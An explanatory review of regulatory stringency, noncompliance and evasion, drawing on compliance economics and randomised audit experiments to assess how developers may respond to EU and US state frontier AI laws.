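# Noncompliance and Evasion When Rules Get Stricter, and What They Predict for Frontier AI Regulation

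## What counts as stringency and evasion, and what frontier AI rules require

Frontier AI regulation places safety duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have enacted such laws, and legislators are already debating stricter ones. Developers could respond to stricter rules by complying, cheating, restructuring their business so that the rules no longer apply to them, or leaving. The American laws are too new to show how developers will respond. California's has been in force since January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. Most of the evidence therefore comes from older fields, chiefly pollution control, finance and data protection, where researchers could observe how firms responded when governments tightened rules.

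Any answer has to distinguish three outcomes: the share of firms that comply, the harm that remains, and the accuracy of what firms report. A stricter rule can improve one of these and worsen another.

### What makes a rule stricter

Stringency means how demanding a rule is, and a government can raise it on four dimensions: the level of the standard, the breadth of coverage, the size of the penalty and the intensity of enforcement. To make a speed limit more stringent, for example, a town could lower it from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour, extend it from the high street to the side roads, raise the fine, or install more speed cameras. A law can be strict on one dimension and lax on another, as when a demanding standard has no inspectors to enforce it.

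Penalty and enforcement together determine the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the probability of being caught and punished. A driver with a 2% chance of paying a €200 fine on each trip faces an expected penalty of €4 per trip. Doubling either the fine or the chance of paying it raises the expected penalty to €8.

### How firms respond

**Table 1. Responses to a stricter rule**

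| Response | What the firm or person does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Does what the rule requires | A driver slows to the new limit |
| Noncompliance | Fails to do what the rule requires, deliberately or not | A driver misses the new sign and keeps to the old speed |
| Evasion | Breaks the rule deliberately and usually conceals it | A café owner leaves cash sales out of the tax return |
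| Avoidance | Lawfully changes conduct or structure so that the rule does not apply | A commuter parks just outside the congestion charge zone and walks in |
| Jurisdiction shopping | Chooses where to locate, register or sell so as to face a weaker rule or regulator | A driver registers a car in a neighbouring state that has no emissions test |
| Threshold gaming | Adjusts or misreports a measured quantity to stay below the line where duties begin | An employer stops hiring at 49 staff because new duties start at 50 |

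Evasion is a kind of noncompliance that, unlike avoidance, is unlawful. Legal scholars use the term "avoision" for conduct between the two that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. For example, a bar that may not sell drinks after midnight might sell very expensive peanuts and give the drinks away.

Threshold gaming can be legal or illegal. If duties begin at 50 staff, an employer who stays at 49 has avoided them, while one who employs 60 and reports 49 has evaded them. Both appear in official statistics as bunching, with more firms just below the threshold than a smooth distribution would show. Telling them apart requires independent measurement of the firm's conduct, meaning data that the firm does not produce or control, such as an inspector's own headcount.

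### Why the compliance rate can fall when nobody's conduct changes

Suppose ten factories emit 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 units of a pollutant. Under a limit of 80, eight of them comply. If the government lowers the limit to 50 and no factory changes its emissions, only five comply, because the factories that emit 60, 70 and 80 units are now over the limit.

A stricter limit can lower the compliance rate even if no firm changes its behavior. If F(x) is the share of firms that emit x or less, the compliance rate under a limit L is F(L), which either falls or stays the same when L is lowered. A drop in compliance after a rule is tightened is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the stricter rule caused any firm to cheat.

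The same factories show that total emissions, true compliance and recorded compliance can change independently. Suppose the three new violators cut their emissions to 55 units each. Total emissions fall from 550 to 505, about 8%, but the compliance rate stays at its new low of 50% because 55 is still over the limit. If those three factories then falsely report 50 units each, recorded compliance returns to 80%, while true compliance stays at 50% and total emissions stay at 505.

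The other dimensions affect the figures in different ways. Wider coverage brings in new firms, and the compliance rate rises or falls depending on how well those firms already comply. More inspections uncover existing violations, so recorded compliance can fall while true compliance holds steady or rises. A higher fine doesn't by itself change which firms are in violation, so if the compliance rate changes after an increase in the fine alone, either conduct or reporting has changed.

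California gives AI developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, and New York will give them 72 hours starting in January 2027. A developer that takes ten days to file every report will then violate New York's law while still complying with California's.

### Training compute

Most of these laws' duties begin at a line drawn in computing power. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. The total number used to train a model is its training compute. For a standard language model, a common approximation puts this total at six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training data:

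training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data thus takes about 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish that training run in about 29 days. The same cluster would need more than nine months to reach 10^26 FLOP.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer acquires legal duties. It appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts. However, the developer calculates that figure from its own records, which leaves room for evasion. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) instructs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the legal definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to consider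 whether outsiders can verify which models and developers fall within them.

### What the laws require as of December 2026

**Table 2. Frontier AI laws in the European Union and the United States**

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP (presumption), or designation by the Commission | Notify within two weeks; evaluate the model; mitigate risks; report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
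| California SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Over 10^26 FLOP; further duties above $500 million revenue | Transparency report; incident reports within 15 days; for large developers, a published safety framework and risk summaries | Attorney General | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Similar to California, with incident reports within 72 hours; for large developers, a disclosure statement every two years | Attorney General; office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one (large developers only); $1,000 a day for an unfiled statement |
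| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Same as California | Similar to New York, with a yearly disclosure statement; for large developers, a safety framework and yearly independent audit from 1 January 2028 | Attorney General; state emergency management agency | Same as New York |

**Coverage.** The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower than the American one, but it only creates a presumption. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the consolidated legal text of July 2026, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk. The provider may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. In December 2024, the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in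 the AI Act* (2024) put the number of companies developing such models at "a handful". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left the threshold unchanged.

The three states all define a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company therefore cannot get under these thresholds by splitting training into stages or by placing its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

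New York adopted this definition only in March 2026, when it amended its original act, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. The original act also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one, and exempted models whose training compute cost less than $100 million. The amendments removed both provisions. Removing distilled models narrowed the law's coverage, while removing the exemption widened it, which is one reason to be wary of calling a law simply "stricter" or "weaker" than its predecessor.

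The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, applies to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates "in whole or in part" in the state. A developer that moved its offices out of New York but kept serving customers there would still be covered.

**Registration.** A registration duty requires telling a public authority that a developer or model exists and falls within a rule. The EU attaches this duty to the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the high-impact condition, or of learning that it will. The Commission publishes a list of the models it has classified and can add a model that its provider failed to report.

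New York and Illinois register the developer instead. A large frontier developer must have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state. The statement gives the developer's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. Neither statute requires it to list individual models or their training compute, although the authorities may ask for more. Each state will publish a list of the developers that have filed. California has no equivalent register.

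**Testing and audits.** An evaluation mandate requires a provider to test its model for dangerous capabilities or failures, or to have it tested or audited. The most direct mandate is Article 55 of the EU Act, which requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), to assess and mitigate the risks, and to report serious incidents.

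The state laws leave far more to the developer. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies and manages catastrophic risk, defined as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and it breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the California law as a system in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check the claims. Because the developer writes much of the standard that binds it, a developer that promises less can have a better compliance record without being any safer. The main check on this is publicity, because a developer that materially changes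 its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring developers to retain an independent third party for a yearly compliance audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and auditor from holding a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result, but the developer still selects and pays the auditor. The auditor must judge whether the developer substantially complied with the act's framework and disclosure duties, but need not run its own tests on the model. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions.

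The maximum fines differ by orders of magnitude. Since 2 August 2026, Article 101 of the EU Act has allowed the Commission to fine providers for intentional or negligent infringement. For a developer with $10 billion in annual turnover, the 3% ceiling comes to $300 million. California's ceiling is $1 million per violation, which is 0.01% of the same developer's turnover, although several violations can add up. A large developer that never filed its New York statement would owe $365,000 a year in daily penalties, plus its unpaid share of the office's costs and any other penalty. Smaller frontier developers have reporting duties in all three states, but the main civil penalties apply only to large ones.

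These are maximum penalties, and the expected penalty also depends on enforcement. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, notes that the final act gives rulemaking power to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. In September 2026, Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported the office's first full-time appointment. By mid-November the office had opened registration, and the state's attorney general had announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Enforcement in New York is thus intensifying before the statute's duties begin.

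Congress has not enacted any federal proposal on frontier AI. One of them, a bipartisan House draft called the Great American AI Act, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, as Maldonado notes. The Trump administration has strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI developers, but Skadden points out that Illinois legislated anyway. California's statute does not apply where federal law preempts it, and all three states let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty through a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent. A federal act could therefore loosen developers' current duties as easily as tighten them.

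## Economic theory of when a stricter rule lowers compliance

Economists usually treat compliance as a gamble. In 1968 Gary Becker proposed that people decide whether to break a law by weighing the gain against the likely punishment, and environmental economists later applied the idea to firms. In the simplest version, which Heyes (1998), in *Making Things Stick*, sets out, a firm that cares only about profit complies if

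cost of complying ≤ probability of detection × penalty

The right-hand side is the expected penalty. Firms differ in their compliance costs. If G(x) is the share of firms that can comply for x or less, the share that complies is G(expected penalty). A stricter standard raises the cost of complying. Unless the expected penalty rises too, some firms that met the old standard will find it cheaper to violate the new one. Unlike the ten factories in the previous section, these firms change their conduct when the rule tightens.

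The expected penalty for breaking a rule can be very small. Viscusi (1986), in *The Structure and Enforcement of Job Safety Regulation*, found that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration inspected so few workplaces that an enterprise could expect a visit less than once every two centuries. Inspectors found fewer than two violations per visit on average, and the average penalty was $57 per violation. The expected penalty for a typical enterprise was therefore less than 60 cents a year. The regulations the agency proposed between 1975 and 1980 had a cost of $100 billion to $500 billion.

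Given such figures, hardly any firm should comply with a rule that costs money, yet many do. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, after Winston Harrington, who noted it in American pollution control. Heyes reviews several explanations. Firms may overestimate their chance of getting caught, and regulators may treat repeat offenders more harshly. A convicted firm can also lose customers, staff and investors. One study estimated that reputational damage made up 86% of the total penalty from environmental prosecutions. The penalty in Becker's condition has to include all of these losses. Because they are hard to measure, the condition is a poor guide to how many firms will comply, but it is more useful for predicting whether compliance will rise or fall when a rule changes.

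### Flat penalties

Suppose each firm chooses an amount of safety effort, a, at a cost of θa². θ is spread evenly across firms between 0 and 1, so a firm with θ = 0.1 pays a tenth of what a firm with θ = 1 pays for the same effort. The rule requires effort of at least s. Any firm that falls short faces an expected penalty of 0.5, regardless of the size of the shortfall.

A firm that plans to violate this rule has no reason to make any effort, because the penalty is the same for a near miss as for doing nothing. Each firm therefore compares the full cost of complying, θs², with the penalty of 0.5, and complies if θ ≤ 0.5/s².

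- At a standard of 0.5, the cutoff is 2, so every firm complies.
- At a standard of 1, the cutoff is 0.5, so half of them comply.
- At a standard of 2, the cutoff is 0.125, so one in eight complies.

Average effort is the share of firms complying multiplied by the standard, which gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The first doubling of the standard halves compliance but leaves average effort unchanged, because the extra effort of firms that still comply offsets the effort lost from those that stop complying. The second doubling halves average effort. A firm with θ = 0.4 raises its effort from 0.5 to 1 after the first doubling and drops it to zero after the second.

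Average effort in this example peaks at a standard of about 0.71, the strictest that every firm will still meet. W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser used this logic in *Optimal Standards with Incomplete Enforcement* (1979) to argue that an agency without the resources to enforce a standard fully should, in most circumstances, choose a laxer one than it would if it could secure full compliance.

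Immordino and Pagano (2003), in *Legal Standards, Enforcement and Corruption*, reach a similar conclusion by working out how much enforcement a standard needs. In the example above, suppose the largest penalty the courts will impose is 10. To make even the firm with the highest compliance costs comply, the agency must detect 10% of violations at a standard of 1, 40% at a standard of 2 and 90% at a standard of 3. Above 3.16, that firm would not comply even if the agency detected every violation. A government that wants the best outcome for its citizens should therefore set lower standards where money is short or inspectors take bribes. They found that environmental standards are stricter in richer and less corrupt countries, although this may also be because richer voters want a cleaner environment.

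### Penalties that grow with the violation

The case for laxer standards depends on the penalty being flat. Jones (1989), in *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*, showed that changing the shape of the penalty can change the advice and even reverse it. She reviewed the inspection and penalty policies in American environmental statutes of the time and concluded that agencies short of resources should make their standards stricter.

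To see why, keep the same firms but let the expected penalty be 1 for each unit by which a firm falls short. A firm now chooses a to minimise

θa² + (s − a)

One more unit of effort costs 2θa and saves 1 in penalties. The firm adds effort until 2θa = 1, or a = 1/(2θ), unless it reaches the standard first. It complies if 1/(2θ) ≥ s, or θ ≤ 1/(2s). The share of firms that comply is therefore 100%, 50% and 25% at the three standards.

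Average effort has two parts. The compliers are a share 1/(2s) of all firms and each does s, so they contribute 0.5 at every standard. The violators have θ between 1/(2s) and 1, and adding up their efforts of 1/(2θ) gives ½ ln(2s). Hence

average effort = 0.5 + ½ ln(2s)

which is 0.5, 0.85 and 1.19 at the three standards.

**Table 3. The same firms under two penalties**

| Standard | Share complying, flat penalty | Average effort, flat penalty | Share complying, growing penalty | Average effort, growing penalty |
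|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 | 100% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 50% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 0.25 | 25% | 1.19 |

Under the growing penalty, compliance falls by three quarters while average effort more than doubles. No firm gives up, and even the firm with the highest costs keeps its effort at 0.5 under all three standards. The firm with θ = 0.4 raises its effort from 0.5 to 1 to 1.25 as the standard gets stricter. Someone who saw only the compliance rates would conclude that the strictest standard had failed under both penalties.

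The penalty that grows with the shortfall is also larger, since a firm that does nothing under a standard of 2 faces an expected penalty of 2 rather than 0.5. To separate the effect of the penalty's size from that of its shape, suppose the penalty is flat but always equal to the standard. Then 100% of firms comply at a standard of 1 and 50% at a standard of 2, and average effort is 1 either way. Raising the flat penalty in step with the standard keeps effort from falling, but in this example only the penalty that grows with the shortfall makes effort keep rising.

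Actual penalties mix the two shapes. *To Comply or Not To Comply?* (Arguedas, 2008) models a penalty with a fixed part and a part that depends on the size of the violation. The fixed part affects only whether a firm complies. Once a firm has decided to violate, only the variable part affects how much it pollutes, a principle called marginal deterrence. If each extra unit of violation adds the same amount to the fine, a violator's pollution does not change when the standard tightens. If each unit adds more than the last, the violator pollutes less. In examples of American water pollution penalties that Arguedas cites, the fixed part ranged from about 3% to 84% of the total, so neither shape is a safe assumption. A statutory maximum also stops a penalty from growing once a violation is large enough to reach it, as California's cap of $1 million per violation could do for AI developers.

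Some later models support very strict standards. Neilson and Kim find that an agency that sets both the emissions standard and the enforcement policy will choose the strictest possible standard if its budget is small enough. Arguedas explains that a tighter limit makes every violation larger, which raises every fine without more inspections. But such a strict standard makes sense only if the agency can't change the penalty schedule. If it can, Arguedas finds that the best policy is a fine proportional to the violation and a standard lenient enough for firms to meet. Conclusions about strict standards therefore differ partly because the regulator has different powers in different models.

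### Contesting the penalty

So far the firm has had only one way to reduce its penalty, which is to make more effort. In *Regulatory Standards, Noncompliance, and Enforcement* (1989), Kambhu gave it a second: hiring lawyers. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, restates the model. A firm that spends h on contesting its fine ends up paying only a share b(h) of it, and this share shrinks as h grows. If the fine is f per unit of shortfall and c(a) is the cost of effort, the firm minimises

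c(a) + h + b(h) × f × (s − a)

At the minimum, two conditions hold:

c′(a) = f × b(h)

−b′(h) × f × (s − a) = 1

Under the first condition, the last unit of effort costs as much as it saves in fines, after accounting for how much lawyers reduce those fines. Under the second, the last dollar spent on lawyers saves one dollar in fines.

Now raise the standard. The violator's shortfall grows, so there is a larger fine to contest and legal spending pays off better. The firm spends more on lawyers, and b(h) falls. Each unit of effort now saves less, because the firm would have escaped more of that fine anyway. So the firm makes less effort. Differentiating the two conditions gives

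da/ds = −(f × b′)² / D

where D is a quantity that must be positive for the firm to be at a minimum. The result is always negative: a higher standard makes a violator that contests its fines do less.

The earlier example, with the expected fine still at 1 per unit of shortfall, shows how large the effect might be. If a firm that spends h on lawyers pays only a share e^(−h) of the expected fine, spending about 0.7 halves it. Under this assumption, the firm with the highest compliance costs (θ = 1) hires no lawyers until the standard passes 1.5, and makes an effort of 0.5. At a standard of 2, it spends 0.53 on lawyers and 0.09 on safety. At a standard of 3, it spends 1.04 on lawyers and 0.03 on safety.

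**Table 4. The growing penalty, with and without lawyers**

| Standard | Share complying, either case | Average effort without lawyers | Average effort with lawyers | Costliest firm's effort with lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 25% | 1.19 | 1.08 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 17% | 1.40 | 0.96 | 0.18 |

Kambhu's result applies to the firms that violate and contest. Firms with low costs still do more when the standard rises, so average effort in the example rises at first and falls only when the standard goes from 2 to 3. The firms that cut back were already making the least effort, which matters if most of the harm comes from the worst performers. The compliance rate does not show any of these changes because it is the same with and without lawyers.

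Raising the fine may not increase compliance. In the example, doubling the fine at a standard of 2 leaves the highest-cost firm's effort at 0.29 and raises its legal spending from 0.53 to 1.23.

Kambhu's result is clear-cut because the fine is proportional to the violation. Heyes points out that with other penalty functions, a higher standard can also raise the fine for each further unit of shortfall. That encourages more effort, so effort may rise or fall overall. Kambhu used the model to explain why regulators might privately apply looser standards than the official ones.

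Nowell and Shogren (1994), in *Challenging the enforcement of environmental regulation*, apply similar reasoning to illegal waste dumping. A firm can pay to use a legal dump, or it can dump illegally and build up a "legal war chest" to fight any fine. Higher fines and closer monitoring make illegal dumping riskier, but they also make the war chest more valuable, so illegal dumping can rise or fall. Of the three policies in their model, only making legal dumping cheaper is certain to reduce illegal dumping, because it gives the firm no new reason to hire lawyers.

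The problem gets worse when several firms could have caused the same damage. Each firm then spends money to shift the blame onto the others, and their efforts partly cancel out. In Nowell and Shogren's model, firms that can visibly commit to fighting their cases overspend on lawyers and dump more illegally. Heyes suggests that an industry body could help by getting firms to agree to contest less.

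These models matter most where litigation is routine. William Reilly, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, said four of every five decisions he made ended up in court, according to Heyes.

### Concealment and false reports

Firms can also spend money in advance to make their violations hard for inspectors to find. Heyes (1994) models this choice in *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous*. A factory might add clean but useless sections so that an inspector who samples a few outlets is less likely to pick the illegal one. It might also buy surrounding land to keep remote sensors at a distance. One large American chemical company financed a long court battle against the use of aerial photography to look for air pollution.

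In the model, the firm divides its spending between preventing violations and hiding them. More frequent inspections give it a reason to do both. If it responds mainly by hiding violations, prevention becomes less valuable because inspectors are less likely to catch them. More frequent inspections or higher fines can then increase pollution.

Heyes derives an exact condition for this. Let p be the probability that an inspection uncovers a violation, and n the firm's spending on concealment. More inspections or higher fines reduce prevention if

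(p′)² > p × p″

where p′ and p″ are the first and second derivatives of p with respect to n. In plain terms, each further unit of concealment must cut the chance of detection by a larger percentage than the one before. Suppose the first million dollars cuts it from 80% to 40% and the second from 40% to 30%. The percentage cuts shrink from 50% to 25%, so stronger enforcement still increases prevention. If instead the chance falls from 80% to 50% and then to 25%, the cuts grow from 37.5% to 50%, and stronger enforcement backfires. Heyes sees no reason to assume that either pattern is the normal one.

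More thorough inspections work better in Heyes's model, which assumes that concealment is less effective against a careful inspector. They discourage firms from hiding violations and always increase prevention. Heyes therefore recommends fewer but more thorough inspections wherever firms can easily make themselves opaque.

A firm can take more care immediately, but it may need years to replace its equipment with a type that is harder to inspect. More frequent inspections therefore increase prevention quickly, but part of that gain fades as the firm adapts, while the benefit of more thorough inspections grows over time. A study that measures results in the first year could overrate more frequent inspections and underrate more thorough ones.

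Many regulators rely on firms to report their own conduct, so a firm that breaks a rule can also lie about it. In *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations* (Harford 1987), a firm chooses how much to pollute and how much to report. It pays a fine on any pollution it reports above the legal limit. If the regulator discovers that it under-reported, it also pays the fine it avoided and a separate penalty for the false report.

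A firm's reported pollution can differ from its true pollution. Suppose a firm emits 10 units if left alone, and when it emits w units, further cuts cost (10 − w)/2 per unit. With a fine of 1 for each unit above the standard, the firm cuts until the marginal cost equals 1, and emits 8. Suppose the regulator also detects false reports 20% of the time, and the penalty for hiding u units is 2u². Hiding one more unit saves 0.8 in expected fines and adds 0.8u in expected penalties, so the firm hides 1 unit and reports 7.

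If the government doubles the fine to 2, the firm emits 6, hides 2 and reports 4. Its true emissions fall by 25%, while its reported emissions fall by 43%. The higher fine reduces the harm and makes the reports less accurate. Tightening the standard from 3 to 2 would change neither the firm's emissions nor its report, because the fine per unit stays the same.

Harford proves both points for fines proportional to the violation, under mild conditions on costs and detection. Results can be even worse in other models with self-reporting. Heyes cites work by Livernois and McKenna in which higher penalties for pollution weaken the incentive to report honestly, and pollution increases as a result.

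### Backfiring when everyone complies

In all of these models, the problem comes from firms that violate the rule. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a case in which a rule reduces safety even though every firm obeys it. A "generalist" develops a general-purpose AI model, and a "specialist" adapts it for a particular use. Both can invest in safety, and they share the revenue from the final product. Each must meet any minimum safety level, or floor, that the regulator sets for it, or leave the market.

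The simplest version of the model has one specialist and treats safety as a single number. Let g be the safety level the generalist reaches and d the final level after the specialist's work. Revenue equals d, the generalist's cost is g², and the specialist's cost is (d − g)². Suppose the two split the revenue equally.

Without regulation, the specialist adds safety until its marginal cost, 2(d − g), equals its half share of the extra revenue, so it adds 0.25. The generalist invests 0.25 by the same reasoning. Final safety is 0.5, and each earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

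Now the regulator requires the specialist, but not the generalist, to reach 0.49. The generalist can stop investing because the specialist must make up the difference. The specialist spends 0.49² ≈ 0.240 to earn 0.245, barely enough profit to stay in the market. The generalist earns 0.245 at no cost, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

The drop can be larger. With an equal split, the generalist earns half the floor if it invests nothing, which is more than 0.1875 whenever the floor is above 0.375. A floor of 0.38 therefore reduces safety by about 24%, from 0.5 to 0.38. A floor below 0.375 has no effect, and one slightly above 0.5 increases safety. A "weak" floor here is one just below the level firms would have reached anyway.

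Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor of this kind exists for any fixed division of the revenue that gives each side a share, provided costs are quadratic, as they are here. The range of harmful floors widens as the generalist's share grows. In their simulation with three specialists, where firms invest in both performance and safety, a floor on the specialists alone reduced safety in two of the three uses.

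Regulating both companies can make both better off. With floors of 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist, safety doubles to 1 and each earns 0.25, more than without regulation. Each company wanted the other to invest more but couldn't trust it to do so, and the floors make that investment mandatory. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason some companies call for regulation.

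The frontier AI laws described in the previous section apply mainly to developers of general-purpose models, so they don't match the arrangement that backfires here. The result is more relevant to proposals to regulate only the uses of AI.

The backfire also depends on good enforcement. If the specialist could ignore the floor without consequence, it would add only its usual 0.25 to the model even if the generalist had invested nothing. The generalist would then earn 0.125, less than the 0.1875 it gets by investing, so it would keep investing. In Viscusi and Zeckhauser's problem, by contrast, a strict standard does damage because enforcement is weak. Better enforcement reduces that danger, but it can create the backfire that Laufer and colleagues describe if the rule is weak and covers only one of the companies.

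### Conditions for each result

Several of these models predict that the compliance rate will fall after a standard tightens, so we cannot tell from a fall in that rate which model applies. Table 5 lists the conditions each result requires and the evidence that would suggest that it applies.

**Table 5. When stricter rules have perverse effects in theory**

| Result | Conditions | Evidence that would point to it |
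|---|---|---|
| A stricter standard reduces the share complying | For some firms that complied before, the extra work costs more than the penalty it avoids | Independent measurements show firms that met the old standard missing the new one |
| A stricter standard reduces average effort (Viscusi and Zeckhauser) | The expected penalty is flat and does not rise with the standard, and some firms already find compliance too costly | Former compliers abandon their efforts altogether |
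| A stricter standard makes violators do less (Kambhu) | Legal spending reduces fines, and fines are proportional to the violation | Legal spending rises and the worst performers get worse |
| Higher fines or more frequent inspections reduce effort (Heyes) | Each further unit of concealment cuts detection by a larger percentage | An early improvement fades as firms replace equipment or procedures |
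| Higher fines make reports less accurate (Harford) | Firms report their own conduct, fines are proportional to the violation, and detection of false reports does not improve | Reported emissions fall by more than measured emissions |
| A safety floor reduces safety although everyone complies (Laufer and colleagues) | The floor covers only the specialist and lies just below the safety level that firms would reach without it | The generalist cuts its safety spending and final products cluster at the floor |

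## Randomised experiments on inspectors, auditors and penalties

Regulators tend to inspect the firms they already suspect, so the most heavily inspected firms are often the dirtiest, and a simple comparison could suggest that inspections increase pollution. Assigning extra inspections at random removes this problem. If the firms that got them later differ from the firms that didn't by more than chance could explain, the inspections must have caused the difference.

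Nearly all of these experiments varied enforcement but not the standard, so they are better evidence on enforcing an existing rule harder than on writing a more demanding one. Most of the subjects were also small firms in middle-income countries, and these firms may respond differently from large companies with legal departments.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An audit firm visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler exhaust, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. Before the experiment, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably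 not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned about half of them to a reformed system for two years. The reform made four changes:

- A lottery assigned each plant its auditor, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one or dismiss a strict one.
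- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of proper measurement and did not depend on the result.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this could happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

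The colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, so the researchers could independently check the auditors' reports there. For suspended particulate matter (soot and dust), auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, while the colleges found 59% over it. About 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The bunching therefore came from auditors making up numbers, not simply from plants cleaning up just enough to comply.

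Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits. The reform reduced false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants in the reformed system, so the improvement did not come from picking more honest auditors.

**Table 6. Reported compliance, true compliance and pollution in Gujarat**

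| Outcome | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limits | 83% | 68% |
| Readings within the limits in an independent survey after the experiment | 57% | 60% (difference could be chance) |
| Average pollution in the same survey | – | 0.21 standard deviations lower |

Pollution fell and true compliance barely changed, although reported compliance fell by 15 percentage points. An official who saw only the audit reports would have concluded that the reform had made plants pollute more.

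Pollution could fall without much change in compliance because the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of violations with readings up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of those with readings over ten times the limit. Accurate reports therefore raised the expected penalty mainly for extreme polluters, which could cut their emissions a lot and still be in violation. This resembles the theoretical case in which penalties grow with the size of the violation, so effort can rise even though few additional firms comply.

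The size of the drop in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. Part of the drop comes from a few plants that were very dirty under the old system, and capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Water pollution fell, with no clear change in air pollution.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the bonus helped, although other things could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that higher pay alone would have done little, because auditors whom nobody checked could simply have kept the money. They also warn that the benefits could fade if auditors and colleges began to collude. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced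 benefits worth $7,300. 3ie, which supported the evaluation, reported that the board was changing its rules to make audits independent.

### Choosing which firms to inspect

Alongside the audit experiment, the same team tested whether more government inspections would help. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate for a random set of plants and required the board to allocate the extra visits at random. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, explains that inspectors who choose their own targets might neglect plants that the law requires them to visit, or might concentrate on the worst polluters.

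Duflo and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the study that plants assigned extra inspections were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for a violation. But the board was no more likely to find extreme polluters, and compliance rose only slightly.

The researchers attribute this result to the extra visits going to the wrong plants. When the board chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times a year. Random visits found fewer of the extreme violators that the board punished heavily. Duflo and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the treated group as in the comparison group. Doubling inspections does not double the expected penalty if the extra visits mostly find violations that carry little punishment.

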